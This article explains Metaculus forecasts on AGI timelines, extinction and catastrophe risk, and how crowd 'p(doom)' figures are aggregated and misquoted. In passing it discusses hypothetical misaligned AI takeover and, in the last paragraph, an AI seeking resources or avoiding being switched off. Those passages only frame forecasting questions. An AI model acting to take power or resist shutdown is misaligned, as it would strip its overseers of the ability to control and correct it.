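# Metaculus forecasts on whether the arrival of AGI goes well, and their use as a crowd p(doom)

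## How Metaculus turns individual guesses into one number

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where users assign probabilities to future events. The site combines their forecasts into one figure per question. Several questions ask whether humanity will survive advanced AI, and people who write about AI risk often quote the figures as the crowd's "p(doom)". Whether that label is accurate depends partly on what goes into the figure.

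P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but it has no agreed definition. The campaign group PauseAI collects estimates from well-known people in its *List of p(doom) values*. The list covers AI taking over from humanity, mass death from an AI-designed biological weapon, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI sets off. PauseAI adds that people often leave out the time horizon. Two people who both say "10%" can easily mean different events by different dates.

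There is no single Metaculus number to quote, even though every question has written rules and many people answer it. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Metaculus forecast of a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100. It also cites another set of Metaculus questions that implied a 12.16% chance that the population falls by more than 95% in the same period. The second figure is about forty times the first, but both can be right because losing 95% of humanity is a broader event than losing everyone. Neither figure is limited to AI.

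### Who forecasts, and what they get for it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin launched Metaculus in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI and other technologies. Anyone can sign up and forecast, so the crowd on a question is made up of people interested enough to answer it, rather than a sample selected by a pollster.

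Metaculus forecasters stake no money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* contrasts this with Kalshi and Polymarket, where people buy and sell shares in outcomes. Metaculus forecasters mostly earn scores. Until late 2023, the main score was a running total of "points". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the two scores that replaced it. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's. Good scores earn medals and places on yearly leaderboards. Only tournaments offer cash prizes.

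Metaculus also leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, so the crowd is human. This matters more than it used to because, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports, AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, including in the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's tournaments.

### The parts of a question

A Metaculus question has a title, a set of resolution criteria and two dates. One of the best known is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted by a user called Anthony (2020). People quote the title, but Metaculus settles the question by its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as each answer, which it compares to a legal contract. Forecasting stops on the closing date, and the scheduled resolution date is when Metaculus expects to have an answer. For this question, both are 1 January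 2200. The scheduled resolution date is often only a placeholder, so if someone builds a qualifying system next year, the question will resolve then.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. A yes/no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous means nobody can establish the facts, and Annulled means the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that failed. Forecasters get no score in either of these two cases.

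Forecasters answer a yes/no question by setting a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. For a date question, they draw a curve that spreads probability over possible dates. A forecast stands unless they change or withdraw it, which they can do until the question closes.

### The community prediction

Metaculus displays the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Without the weighting, if three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is the middle forecast, 60%. If the third person lowers their forecast to 1%, the median is still 60%, while the average falls from 53% to 47%.

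Metaculus takes each person's latest standing forecast and numbers these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to *n* (the newest). Forecast number *k* gets a weight proportional to e^√k. On a yes/no question, the site sorts the forecasts by probability and finds the point with half of the total weight on either side. On a date question, it pools everyone's probability curves using the same weights and displays the median of the pooled curve.

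Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √*n* new or updated forecasts will substantially change the result. That means eight people for a question with 70 forecasters, and 44 for one with 1,900. This fits the formula, which gives the newest √*n* forecasts roughly two-fifths of the total weight. If 1,900 forecasts are standing, the newest 59 or so carry as much weight as the other 1,841, and the older half of the crowd counts for practically nothing. The result therefore mostly reflects people who made or updated their forecasts recently, even though the count of 1,900 includes everyone who has ever forecast on the question.

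A forecaster who has not changed their mind can stay in that recent group by entering the same number again. Metaculus introduced a button for this in *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* and said that reaffirming does not help the forecaster's own score but should improve the aggregate.

In *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, Metaculus employee Nikos Bosse tested how much single users matter by recomputing the community prediction with each of them left out. More than 90% of contributions changed its accuracy by 2% or less, though on some questions with over a hundred forecasters one person changed it by 5–10%. Forecasts far from the current community prediction did not seem to matter much, but entering exactly the current figure sometimes did, probably because it makes the median slower to move afterwards. Bosse found the aggregation method "a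 bit jumpy" but hard to beat.

### The other aggregate, now gone

Older quotations may refer to a different number, the "Metaculus Prediction", which the company deprecated in November 2024. According to Metaculus, it weighted forecasters by their past performance and then extremised the result, pushing it further towards 0% or 100%.

The community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction could differ widely. The 12.16% chance of losing most of humanity, given above, was the community prediction, while the Metaculus Prediction on the same questions implied 3.66%. The forecasters were the same, so this more than threefold gap came entirely from how the site combined their forecasts.

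In general, the Metaculus Prediction and the community prediction were about equally accurate. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. (A Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probabilities. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.) The difference was larger on AI questions. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an analysis of data up to April 2023, reports scores on 64 resolved AI questions of 0.160 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.210 for the community prediction, which is not far from the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The community prediction, which is the aggregate that survived, therefore has the weaker record on AI, though 64 questions is a small sample.

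### What a headline of "1%" leaves out

Metaculus defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that passes a stated list of tests. By October 2024, 70 people had answered its question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* The community prediction was 1%, and the mean of the forecasts, also shown on the page, was 13.2%.

Because the median is 1%, half of the weight lies at or below 1% and adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half must add the remaining 12.7 points, so its forecasts average at least 25.4%. They average at most 26.3%, which would happen if everyone in the low half had entered the minimum of 0.1%. This assumes that the site weights the mean in the same way as the median.

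The two numbers don't show who is in that upper half. If every forecast had equal weight, 35 people at about 25% would produce this mean, and so would nine people at 95%, with everyone else at 1% in both cases. Serious worry would be common in the first crowd, while the second would contain a few people who are nearly sure of extinction. With recency weights, the two newest of 70 forecasts carry almost 13% of the weight, so two new forecasts of 99.9% could account for nearly the whole gap between 1% and 13.2%. They might come from alarmed experts or from people who weren't forecasting seriously. The median would be 1% in all of these cases.

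Metaculus uses a median because a few extreme forecasts barely move it. *Metaculus and medians* points out that giving each user one vote and taking the median will mostly shut out "all the lizardmen", the people who give absurd answers to any survey. The same post quotes a complaint from a friend who was confident that a particular forecast was wrong but had no way to bet heavily against it. A well-informed dissenter can move the price in a market, but on Metaculus they get only one vote, and the median ignores how far that vote is from the others.

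On about 850 resolved yes/no questions, the median did better than the ordinary mean, and a geometric mean, which also reduces the influence of high outliers, did slightly better than both. Those questions were about events whose outcomes people would be around to check, so the result is weak evidence about extinction forecasts, where a minority at 50% could be trolls or the only forecasters who have thought about the question.

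The choice also depends on what the number is for. The 1% figure is right for describing a typical forecaster on this question. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, with no idea which of the 70 forecasters to trust, would do better to average their forecasts and start from something closer to 13%. "The crowd says 1%" makes it sound as though the forecasters agreed. By 26 October 2026, the question had 168 forecasters and the crowd forecast was still 1%.

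### What counts as AGI, and when the crowd expects it

A forecast about life after AGI also depends on what qualifies as AGI. Metaculus has two long-running questions on its arrival, with different tests.

For "weakly general" AI, a single system must do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
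- beat three-quarters of human students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admission test, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

"General" AI faces a harder list:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are actively trying to unmask the machine
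- assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions
- at least 90% average accuracy on a broad question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject
- at least 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt

Both questions require the system to be "unified". Under the criteria Matuschak quotes, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, so that combining separate programs doesn't qualify. Under *When will the first general AI system*, the harder question resolves through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first.

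These lists only loosely match the everyday idea of AGI. All the tasks are short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to do most people's jobs. A system could also forecast better than any human and still not count because it cannot assemble a model car. Even the weaker list is awkward, because it requires old SAT papers to be kept out of the training data, and developers who train on much of the internet have little reason to do that.

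The forecast dates change a lot. Metaculus had 1,663 forecasters on the weaker question in July 2025, and Anthony's question page listed both dates in October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the harder question from March 2026. The latest listing, from Metaculus on 26 October 2026, shows about 1,800 forecasters on the weaker question and 1,900 on the harder one. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the probability.

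| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

Over the year to October 2026, the forecast date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the date for weakly general AI hardly changed. The gap between them shrank from over five and a half years to just over three.

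In the last row, the range for weakly general AI starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the listing, so the pooled forecast gave a quarter of its probability to days that had already passed. This is probably because a fair number of forecasters think that an existing system already meets the criteria, or would if somebody ran the tests. The answer to a "when" question on Metaculus is the day the criteria were met, though the administrators may settle it long afterwards. Old forecasts that nobody has updated may also contribute, but they carry little weight.

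## What the questions ask and what forecasters have answered

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, rather than a system that barely passes an AGI test. In October 2026, the median forecast from 357 people on Metaculus was that the first superintelligence would arrive 28 months after the first weakly general AI, though the middle half of the probability ran from 8 months to almost ten years. Counting 28 months from the forecast date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for "general" AI. These forecasts may still be consistent, because the harder AGI list requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and a superintelligence that couldn't do this would fail. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, named robotics as one of the two criteria that AI seemed furthest from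 meeting.

Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023) alone lists 56 questions about what happens after AGI arrives. The questions differ in what counts as a bad outcome, when it has to happen and what forecasters must assume. The forecasts of disaster discussed below range from 1% to 50%.

### A "positive transition"

The Metaculus question closest to whether AI goes well is *Will there be a positive transition*, whose full title specifies a world where AI is radically smarter than humans. It opened on 23 April 2020 and closes on 1 January 2300.

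The background text quotes a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence couldn't at least help solve. He thought that, with advanced nanotechnology, it could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and that it could also let people live indefinitely by reversing ageing or uploading their minds. This is far better than a world where AI makes everyone somewhat richer and nothing terrible happens, so forecasters who read it before answering may set a high bar for "positive".

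Stored copies of the page omit the resolution criteria, and the title doesn't specify how to judge whether a transition was positive or how the question resolves if nobody has built such an AI by 2300. If it would then resolve No, a forecaster who thinks superintelligence is impossible should enter close to 0%, and part of the gap between the forecast and 100% would reflect doubt that such an AI will be built by then, rather than danger.

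The forecast was 65% in an early snapshot with 109 forecasts, probably from around 2021, and had fallen to 50% with 451 forecasters by October 2025. People may have become more pessimistic as AI improved, or the hundreds who joined later may have been more pessimistic from the start, and two readings aren't enough to tell which. It's also hard to know how much thought went into a median of exactly 50%, since that is a natural number to enter when you have no idea.

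### Extinction

Forecasts are far lower when the title mentions extinction or something close to it.

| Question | Date | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | October 2024 | 1% | 70 |
| | October 2025 | 2% | 142 |
| | October 2026 | 1% | 168 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | January 2025 | 1% | 44 |
| | October 2025 | 2% | 76 |
| Humans extinct before 2100, from any cause | around 2021 | 1% | (682 forecasts) |
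| | November 2025 | 1% | about 1,700 |

The five-year question opened on Metaculus on 22 July 2024. Stored copies of it also lack the resolution criteria, but its title is plainer. The title doesn't specify a cause, so a pandemic or nuclear war in those five years would presumably count too.

Five years is a short time. Forecasters give a 25% chance that superintelligence will arrive more than nine years after weakly general AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and expects superintelligence to kill everyone in 2040 should answer this question with a number near 0%. The closing date of 1 January 2036 is also tight, because the five years will be up by then only if AGI arrives before 2031. The latest forecast date for general AI is less than two months before that cutoff.

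The question is one of 33 in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* series (2024), and forecasts on most of the others don't measure the chance that humanity survives. Unless a question specifies otherwise, forecasters must assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. (The extinction question must be an exception, because the assumption would settle its answer.) In October 2026, for example, the median forecast for the human population five years after AGI was 8.79 billion, with the middle half of the probability between 8.4 and 9.28 billion. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone could enter the same numbers, because they apply only to futures in which it doesn't, so the forecast is not evidence of confidence that humanity will survive.

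The staff member who announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* held a similar view. They put their own p(doom) at around 60%, and wanted to look at futures in which humanity survives because they thought more important changes of course lay ahead in them. They advised readers to more or less defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics, but to check forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to certain long-term forecasts.

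For the futures where people survive, the series has forecasts that bear on whether AGI goes well. In October 2026, Metaculus had these medians for five years after AGI:

- world economic growth of 7.4% a year
- 39.7% of the US population in work, against roughly 60% in recent years
- 6.5% of people in extreme poverty
- a 1% chance that an AI "windfall clause", a company's promise to share extreme profits, has come into effect

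So the typical forecaster expects a boom in which many Americans lose their jobs and no company has had to share a windfall. Only 28 to 41 people answered each of these questions, so a few new forecasters could change any of the results. *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), another question in the series, had an 11% forecast from 44 people in November 2025. Forecasters at that time also gave a 5% chance that a "long reflection" would be underway, meaning a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

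The question on a population below 5,000 has a different origin. lbiii (2024) posed it as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The threshold is presumably there so that the question still resolves Yes if a few people survive a catastrophe. According to *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, a version on the play-money prediction market Manifold, the wording is slightly edited from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute.

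For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments. From the interviews they drew 75 questions about other events whose answers would change the participants' views on AI risk. They then measured how much each answer would tell a forecaster about whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Figures on Manifold illustrate the idea, although they come from very little trading. If an AI catastrophe happens before 2050, the chance of the human population falling below 5,000 was 66% with an insufficient response and 4% with a good enough one. Learning how good the response was would therefore change a forecast a lot. On Metaculus, 34 people gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

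In January 2025, the 44 Metaculus forecasters on the below-5,000 question had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. They were as divided as the forecasters on the five-year question.

Far more people have answered the oldest of the extinction questions, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers extinction from any cause. The background text includes the median answer of 19% from an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, with a warning that such a conference mostly attracts people who already think the risk is high. The top factor that users listed as raising the risk is an AI smarter than humans that wants to wipe them out.

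In autumn 2025, the forecast was 1% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Extinction from any cause should be at least about as likely as near-extinction from AI. The more likely explanation for the gap is that the 76 people who sought out a question about AI risk are probably more worried than the 1,700 who answered the general one, which alone could account for a difference of one percentage point. The two forecasts could also be consistent if, in half of the futures where AI pushes humanity below 5,000, a few people are still alive in 2100.

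Metaculus also has a question about when the last human would die, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). In October 2025, the median of 71 forecasters was February 2046. They had to take AI-caused extinction as given, so their answers give no probability of extinction, and someone who considers it a one-in-a-thousand chance could enter the same date.

### Risk by the date AGI arrives

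Forecasters gave much higher probabilities on a Metaculus question about how the danger varies with AGI's arrival date, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI* (2022). They give a separate probability of existential catastrophe for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. Existential catastrophe includes futures where people survive but permanently lose most of their prospects.

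The question grew out of a discussion a few weeks earlier. elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, pointed out that many surveys had covered AI risk and AI timelines, but apparently none had covered how one depends on the other. The table compares elifland's answers with the Metaculus forecasts, which come from a copy of the page that probably dates from 2025.

| If AGI arrives in | Metaculus: risk | elifland: risk | elifland: chance of AGI in this period |
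|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 – 2024 | 50% | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 50% | 25% |
| 2060 or later (Metaculus: to 2099) | 15% | 45% | 38% |

Multiplying each of elifland's risks by the chance of AGI arriving in that period, then adding the results, gives an overall risk of about 50%. The same calculation with the Metaculus risks and the same timings gives 22%. The Metaculus forecasters were therefore less worried overall than elifland, but they thought timing mattered far more.

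elifland explained why timing might matter only moderately. In half of all futures, things turn out fine. Ten percentage points of that come from futures where it is fairly easy to make AI systems do what people intend. Another 20 come from hard technical work, and a further 20 from hard technical work plus governments and companies coordinating to slow down. Extra years hardly affect the easy futures. They help most where everything depends on technical work, because researchers have more time and the field can grow. For coordination, elifland wasn't even sure that delay helps, since the companies in the lead later on might care less about safety.

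The drop in the Metaculus numbers from 50% to 28% at the start of 2030 combines any benefit from extra time with the effects of slower progress. If AGI takes until 2045, progress was probably slow or difficult, and gradual progress may be safer whether or not anybody chose to delay it. The drop therefore does not mean that delaying AGI by a few months would nearly halve the risk.

The risk also depends on the definition of AGI, and a reader of elifland's thread asked which one it used. Metaculus forecasts from October 2026 put weakly general AI in 2027, when the risk is 50%, and general AI in late 2030, when it is 28%. As recently as June 2026, the forecast for general AI was February 2033. Another shift half as large would move general AI into the 50% period too.

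The large gap between this 50% and the 2% for extinction within five years of AGI comes partly from the wording. The arrival-date question includes catastrophes that people survive, and it has no five-year limit. Still, a forecaster who held both views would have to believe that almost every catastrophe from early AGI either leaves survivors or takes more than five years to kill everyone. Some people do believe that, but the two forecasts probably also come from different people.

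### Aaronson's five worlds

In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), forecasters divide 100% among five futures that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched in 2023. The scheduled resolution date is 1 January 2050. In early 2025, 220 forecasters gave these shares:

- **Futurama, 27.1%.** AI changes life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, mostly for the better.
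- **AI-Dystopia, 22.9%.** AI is about as powerful as in Futurama, but the result is surveillance, inequality and oppression.
- **Singularia, 19.9%.** Superhuman AI takes charge and treats people well.
- **Paperclipalypse, 18.1%.** Superhuman AI destroys humanity. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.
- **AI-Fizzle, 12%.** Progress runs out of steam.

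Later in 2025, with 245 forecasters, Metaculus had Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. That left 25.5% for Paperclipalypse and AI-Fizzle together, down from 30.1%.

An 18% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2050 is inconsistent with a 2% chance that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The question format may largely explain the discrepancy. People who have to split 100% among five named options tend towards equal shares, and all five shares here are within eight points of 20%. Someone who would enter 2% on a yes/no question may hesitate to give so little to one of five listed futures. The ranking is therefore more informative than the exact shares, although only small margins separate the options. The creator of Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, a market on the same five worlds, calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

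The comparison between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two worlds on the list where AI becomes vastly more capable than people, is less exposed to this problem. Forecasters gave them almost equal shares. This roughly even split on how such AI would turn out matches the 50% on the positive-transition question.

### Who builds it

Forecasters are more confident about who will build AGI. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the research group responsible for AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation at 87% (129 forecasters), and the chance that it will be part of a government project at 11% (97 forecasters).

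By August 2025, 61 people had answered Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), giving Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By October 2026, the question had 98 forecasters. The October 2026 listing of AGI questions has none on which country will build AGI first, but Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, so the 2025 shares imply at least a 74% chance that an American company will.

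Despite the low figure for a government project, forecasters seem to expect governments to get involved. The median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028, well before the date for general AI. Perhaps they think a state programme would start too late to build AGI first, or that it would pay companies to do the work.

These forecasts mainly help people working on safety decide where to direct their efforts. If the 87% is right, regulating and pressuring companies matters more than the internal procedures of a government laboratory. But the number doesn't distinguish careful companies from reckless ones, and it isn't the probability that things go well. Estimating that probability would require forecasts of the outcome for each possible developer, such as the chance of extinction if Alphabet builds AGI and the chance if a government does.

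Two smaller questions bear more directly on whether AGI goes well. In October 2025, 59 Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that transformative AI will result in a "singleton", a world with a single dominant power, whose identity and motives would then matter much more. In November 2025, 35 forecasters gave a 67% chance that some leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026. They gave 40% for 2030 and 24% for 2036.

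## How a forecast becomes a quoted probability of doom

Metaculus has no question called "p(doom)", so a writer who wants the crowd's figure has to use an existing question as a substitute or calculate a number from several.

### Subtracting the good outcome

In October 2025, the forecast for a positive transition to a world with superhuman AI was 50%. It's tempting to subtract this from 100% and conclude that the crowd gives AI a 50% chance of ending in disaster. That would be right only if every "no" were a disaster. The title contains two conditions, that radically smarter-than-human AI arrives and that the transition is positive, and many futures fail one or the other:

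- Nobody builds such an AI by 2300.
- A nuclear war or a pandemic wrecks civilisation first.
- The AI arrives, and people live on in a world that is mixed or somewhat worse than today's.
- A small group uses the AI to rule everyone else for good.
- The AI kills everyone.

Many people would call only the last of these doom, though a permanent dictatorship also counts as an existential catastrophe. The first two might void the question instead of resolving it as No, depending on its exact terms. Either way, the subtraction gives an upper limit on the probability of doom, and the true probability could be far lower.

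The five-worlds question gives a rough idea of how far the forecast for doom falls below the figure reached by subtraction, although its deadline is 2050. In early 2025, forecasters gave the two good worlds, Futurama and Singularia, a combined 47%. Subtracting that from 100% would imply a 53% chance of doom, but the same forecasters gave only 18% to the world where AI destroys humanity. The other 35 points went to a world of oppression and one where AI fizzles out. Futurama might not count as a positive transition, because AI there needn't be radically smarter than people. Without Futurama, subtraction gives 80%, and the forecast for destruction is still 18%.

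The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* has an entry for Metaculus based on the positive-transition question. The entry's answer is "Probably not", which is labelled as the editors' own estimate. The page quotes statements from October 2023, so the entry probably dates from then or later. It treats a forecast about whether things go well as an answer about extinction, without allowing for outcomes in between. The site similarly uses a broader estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as an answer about extinction. His 10–25% was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which people might survive.

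### Multiplying along the Ragnarök series

Tamay Besiroglu began the Ragnarök series in October 2018. It covers several possible causes of a global catastrophe, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and AI. Besiroglu (2019), in *Ragnarök series*, reported the results for each danger. For AI, the calculation multiplies three forecasts:

- the chance that the human population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, from Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018)
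- the chance that an AI failure is the cause if a global catastrophe happens, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018)
- the chance that an AI catastrophe reduces the population by 95% or more, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019)

In an early snapshot, probably from around 2021, the forecasts were 24%, 22% and 51%. Multiplying the first two gives a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying that by the third gives a 2.7% chance that AI wipes out at least 95% of humanity. The table repeats the calculation for later dates.

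| Reading | 10% fall | AI is the cause | 95% fall if AI catastrophe | Implied AI catastrophe | Implied 95% fall from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2021 | 24% | 22% | 51% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 35% | 36.9% | 45% | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| October 2025 | 33% | 28% | 25% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

The October 2024 figures come from the *Ragnarök Question Series* by Besiroglu, who posts on Metaculus as Tamay. Metaculus listed the October 2025 forecasts for AI as the cause and for a 95% fall, and jzima's extinction question listed the forecast for a 10% fall. By June 2026, 468 forecasters in the *Ragnarök* series put the probability that AI would be the cause at 25%.

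The implied risk nearly tripled between 2021 and October 2024, to 7.5%, then fell by more than two-thirds in a year. Most of that drop came from the forecast for a 95% fall, which went from 68% to 25%. It was already down to 45% by the winter, when the number of forecasters had grown only from 226 to 241. Metaculus says that a group the size of the square root of the number of forecasters can change a forecast substantially. For 226 forecasters that is about 15, the number who joined, though existing forecasters may also have updated. A few people could therefore change the figure within months of someone quoting it.

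All three values also need to have the same date. Combining the first two from October 2025 with the old 68% would give 6.3% instead of 2.3%.

The probability that three things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both. This multiplication is exact for one person's beliefs but approximate for Metaculus, because the inputs are medians from different groups of forecasters. In October 2025, the three questions had 413, 432 and 299 forecasters.

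Multiplying medians can mislead even when the same people make every forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. If one happens, they put the chance of a 95% fall at 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Their own probabilities of a 95% fall from AI are then 0.9%, 1% and 25%. The median of these is 1%, but multiplying the two earlier medians, 10% and 50%, gives 5%.

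The calculation also treats the catastrophe as a single event with a single cause. But nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity in 2040 and AI could kill another tenth in 2070. In one tally of the series, the forecasts for the different causes were:

- AI, 34%
- nuclear war, 30%
- biotechnology, 27%
- other causes, 21%
- natural pandemics, 11%
- climate change, 6%
- nanotechnology, 3%

These add up to 132%. Some forecasters may expect several catastrophes, or one catastrophe with several causes. Each question may also attract people who are especially worried about its subject. If that worry explains the whole excess, scaling the percentages down to total 100% would reduce AI's share to 26%, and any probability of doom calculated from it would fall by a quarter.

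Forecasters also disagreed more than the medians show. In the winter of 2024–25, the middle half of forecasts ran from 15% to 50% for a 10% fall, from 15% to 75% for AI as the cause, and from 13% to 86% for a 95% fall. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives 0.3%, and multiplying the high ends gives 32%.

A 95% fall in population isn't quite what most people mean by doom either, since it would leave about 400 million people alive at today's numbers. The calculation also leaves out a future where AI takes permanent control and hardly anyone dies, which many people would include in their p(doom).

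### Where people have quoted the results

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes, argued about their estimates in teams and revised them. In 2023, the institute and Rose Hadshar published a summary of the AI results alongside two Metaculus figures. Metaculus gave a 3.99% chance that AI reduces the population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that AI reduces it by more than 95%.

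The 3.99% can fairly be compared with the superforecasters' 2.13%, because the events are nearly the same. The 1.9% appears in the row for extinction, where the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Their question covered only outcomes in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive, whereas the Metaculus figure includes outcomes with hundreds of millions of survivors. A footnote gives the Metaculus definition, but a reader who looks only at the table will think that Metaculus forecasters were five times as worried about the same event.

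jzima's page lists a forecast that helps here. In October 2025, 44 people gave a 22% chance that humans would go extinct within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. Multiplying 1.9% by 22% gives 0.42%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.38%. The 22% comes from few people and a later date, so the close match is partly luck, but the definitions could account for the whole gap.

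The summary also doesn't specify which Metaculus aggregate the 3.99% came from. The old Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, implied a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe in June 2022 and 6.16% in September 2023. The 3.99% lies between these figures, so it probably came from that aggregate and not the community prediction.

In 2022, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a 25% chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, in which AI systems seize power against their makers' intentions. A reader pointed out that this was about ten times "the Metaculus estimate of 2-2.5%" and linked to the Ragnarök results. People who replied mostly discussed which group forecasts better. But the two forecasts also cover different events, since an AI could take over and leave most people alive. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe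 would come before advanced AI, which raises its estimate.

The 25% combined eleven forecasts that ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Before joining, five members had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The figure for those five was 14%.

The most startling quotation comes from a March 2024 document that lists Metaculus forecasts as inputs for a model of humanity's long-term survival. It gives "~48% (!)" as the probability that AGI is developed by 2100 and kills more than 95% of humans. The number links to a question about how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. Forecasters answering that question assume that AGI arrives in a given period, but the document presents their estimate as the probability that AGI both arrives and causes the catastrophe. The question also covers catastrophes that people survive.

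To calculate an overall risk from forecasts for separate periods, you have to weight each period's risk by the chance that AGI arrives in it, as elifland did. With the later Metaculus values of 50% for 2025–2029 and 28% for the 2030s, an overall risk of 48% would require about a 91% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, with the remaining 9% in the 2030s. The 48% figure should also have raised suspicion because the document's own list gives a 36% chance that the population falls by 10% before 2100 from any cause. A 48% chance that AGI kills 95% of people is consistent with that only if much of the killing happens after 2100 or takes many years.

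The tournament's follow-up survey shows how much a condition like this can matter. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

### Do the forecasts contradict one another?

Michael Dickens wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post that compared the 0.3% chance of extinction with the implied 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population. Dickens trusts Metaculus on elections and wanted an aggregate forecast of existential risk that could be trusted in the same way. The post also listed the risks by AGI's arrival date. These risks then ranged from 9.3% to 50%, which Dickens thought might be consistent with the 12.16% but not with the 0.3%.

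One commenter replied that a 95% fall in population is not extinction, then recalculated with newer forecasts and got 3.5% for such a fall, compared with 0.5% for extinction. Both figures can be right if about 14% of such falls lead to extinction, which is a reasonable belief.

Many tournament participants would have agreed. Their most common argument against AI extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and around ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Other forecasters argued that a superhuman AI could develop weapons nobody has thought of.

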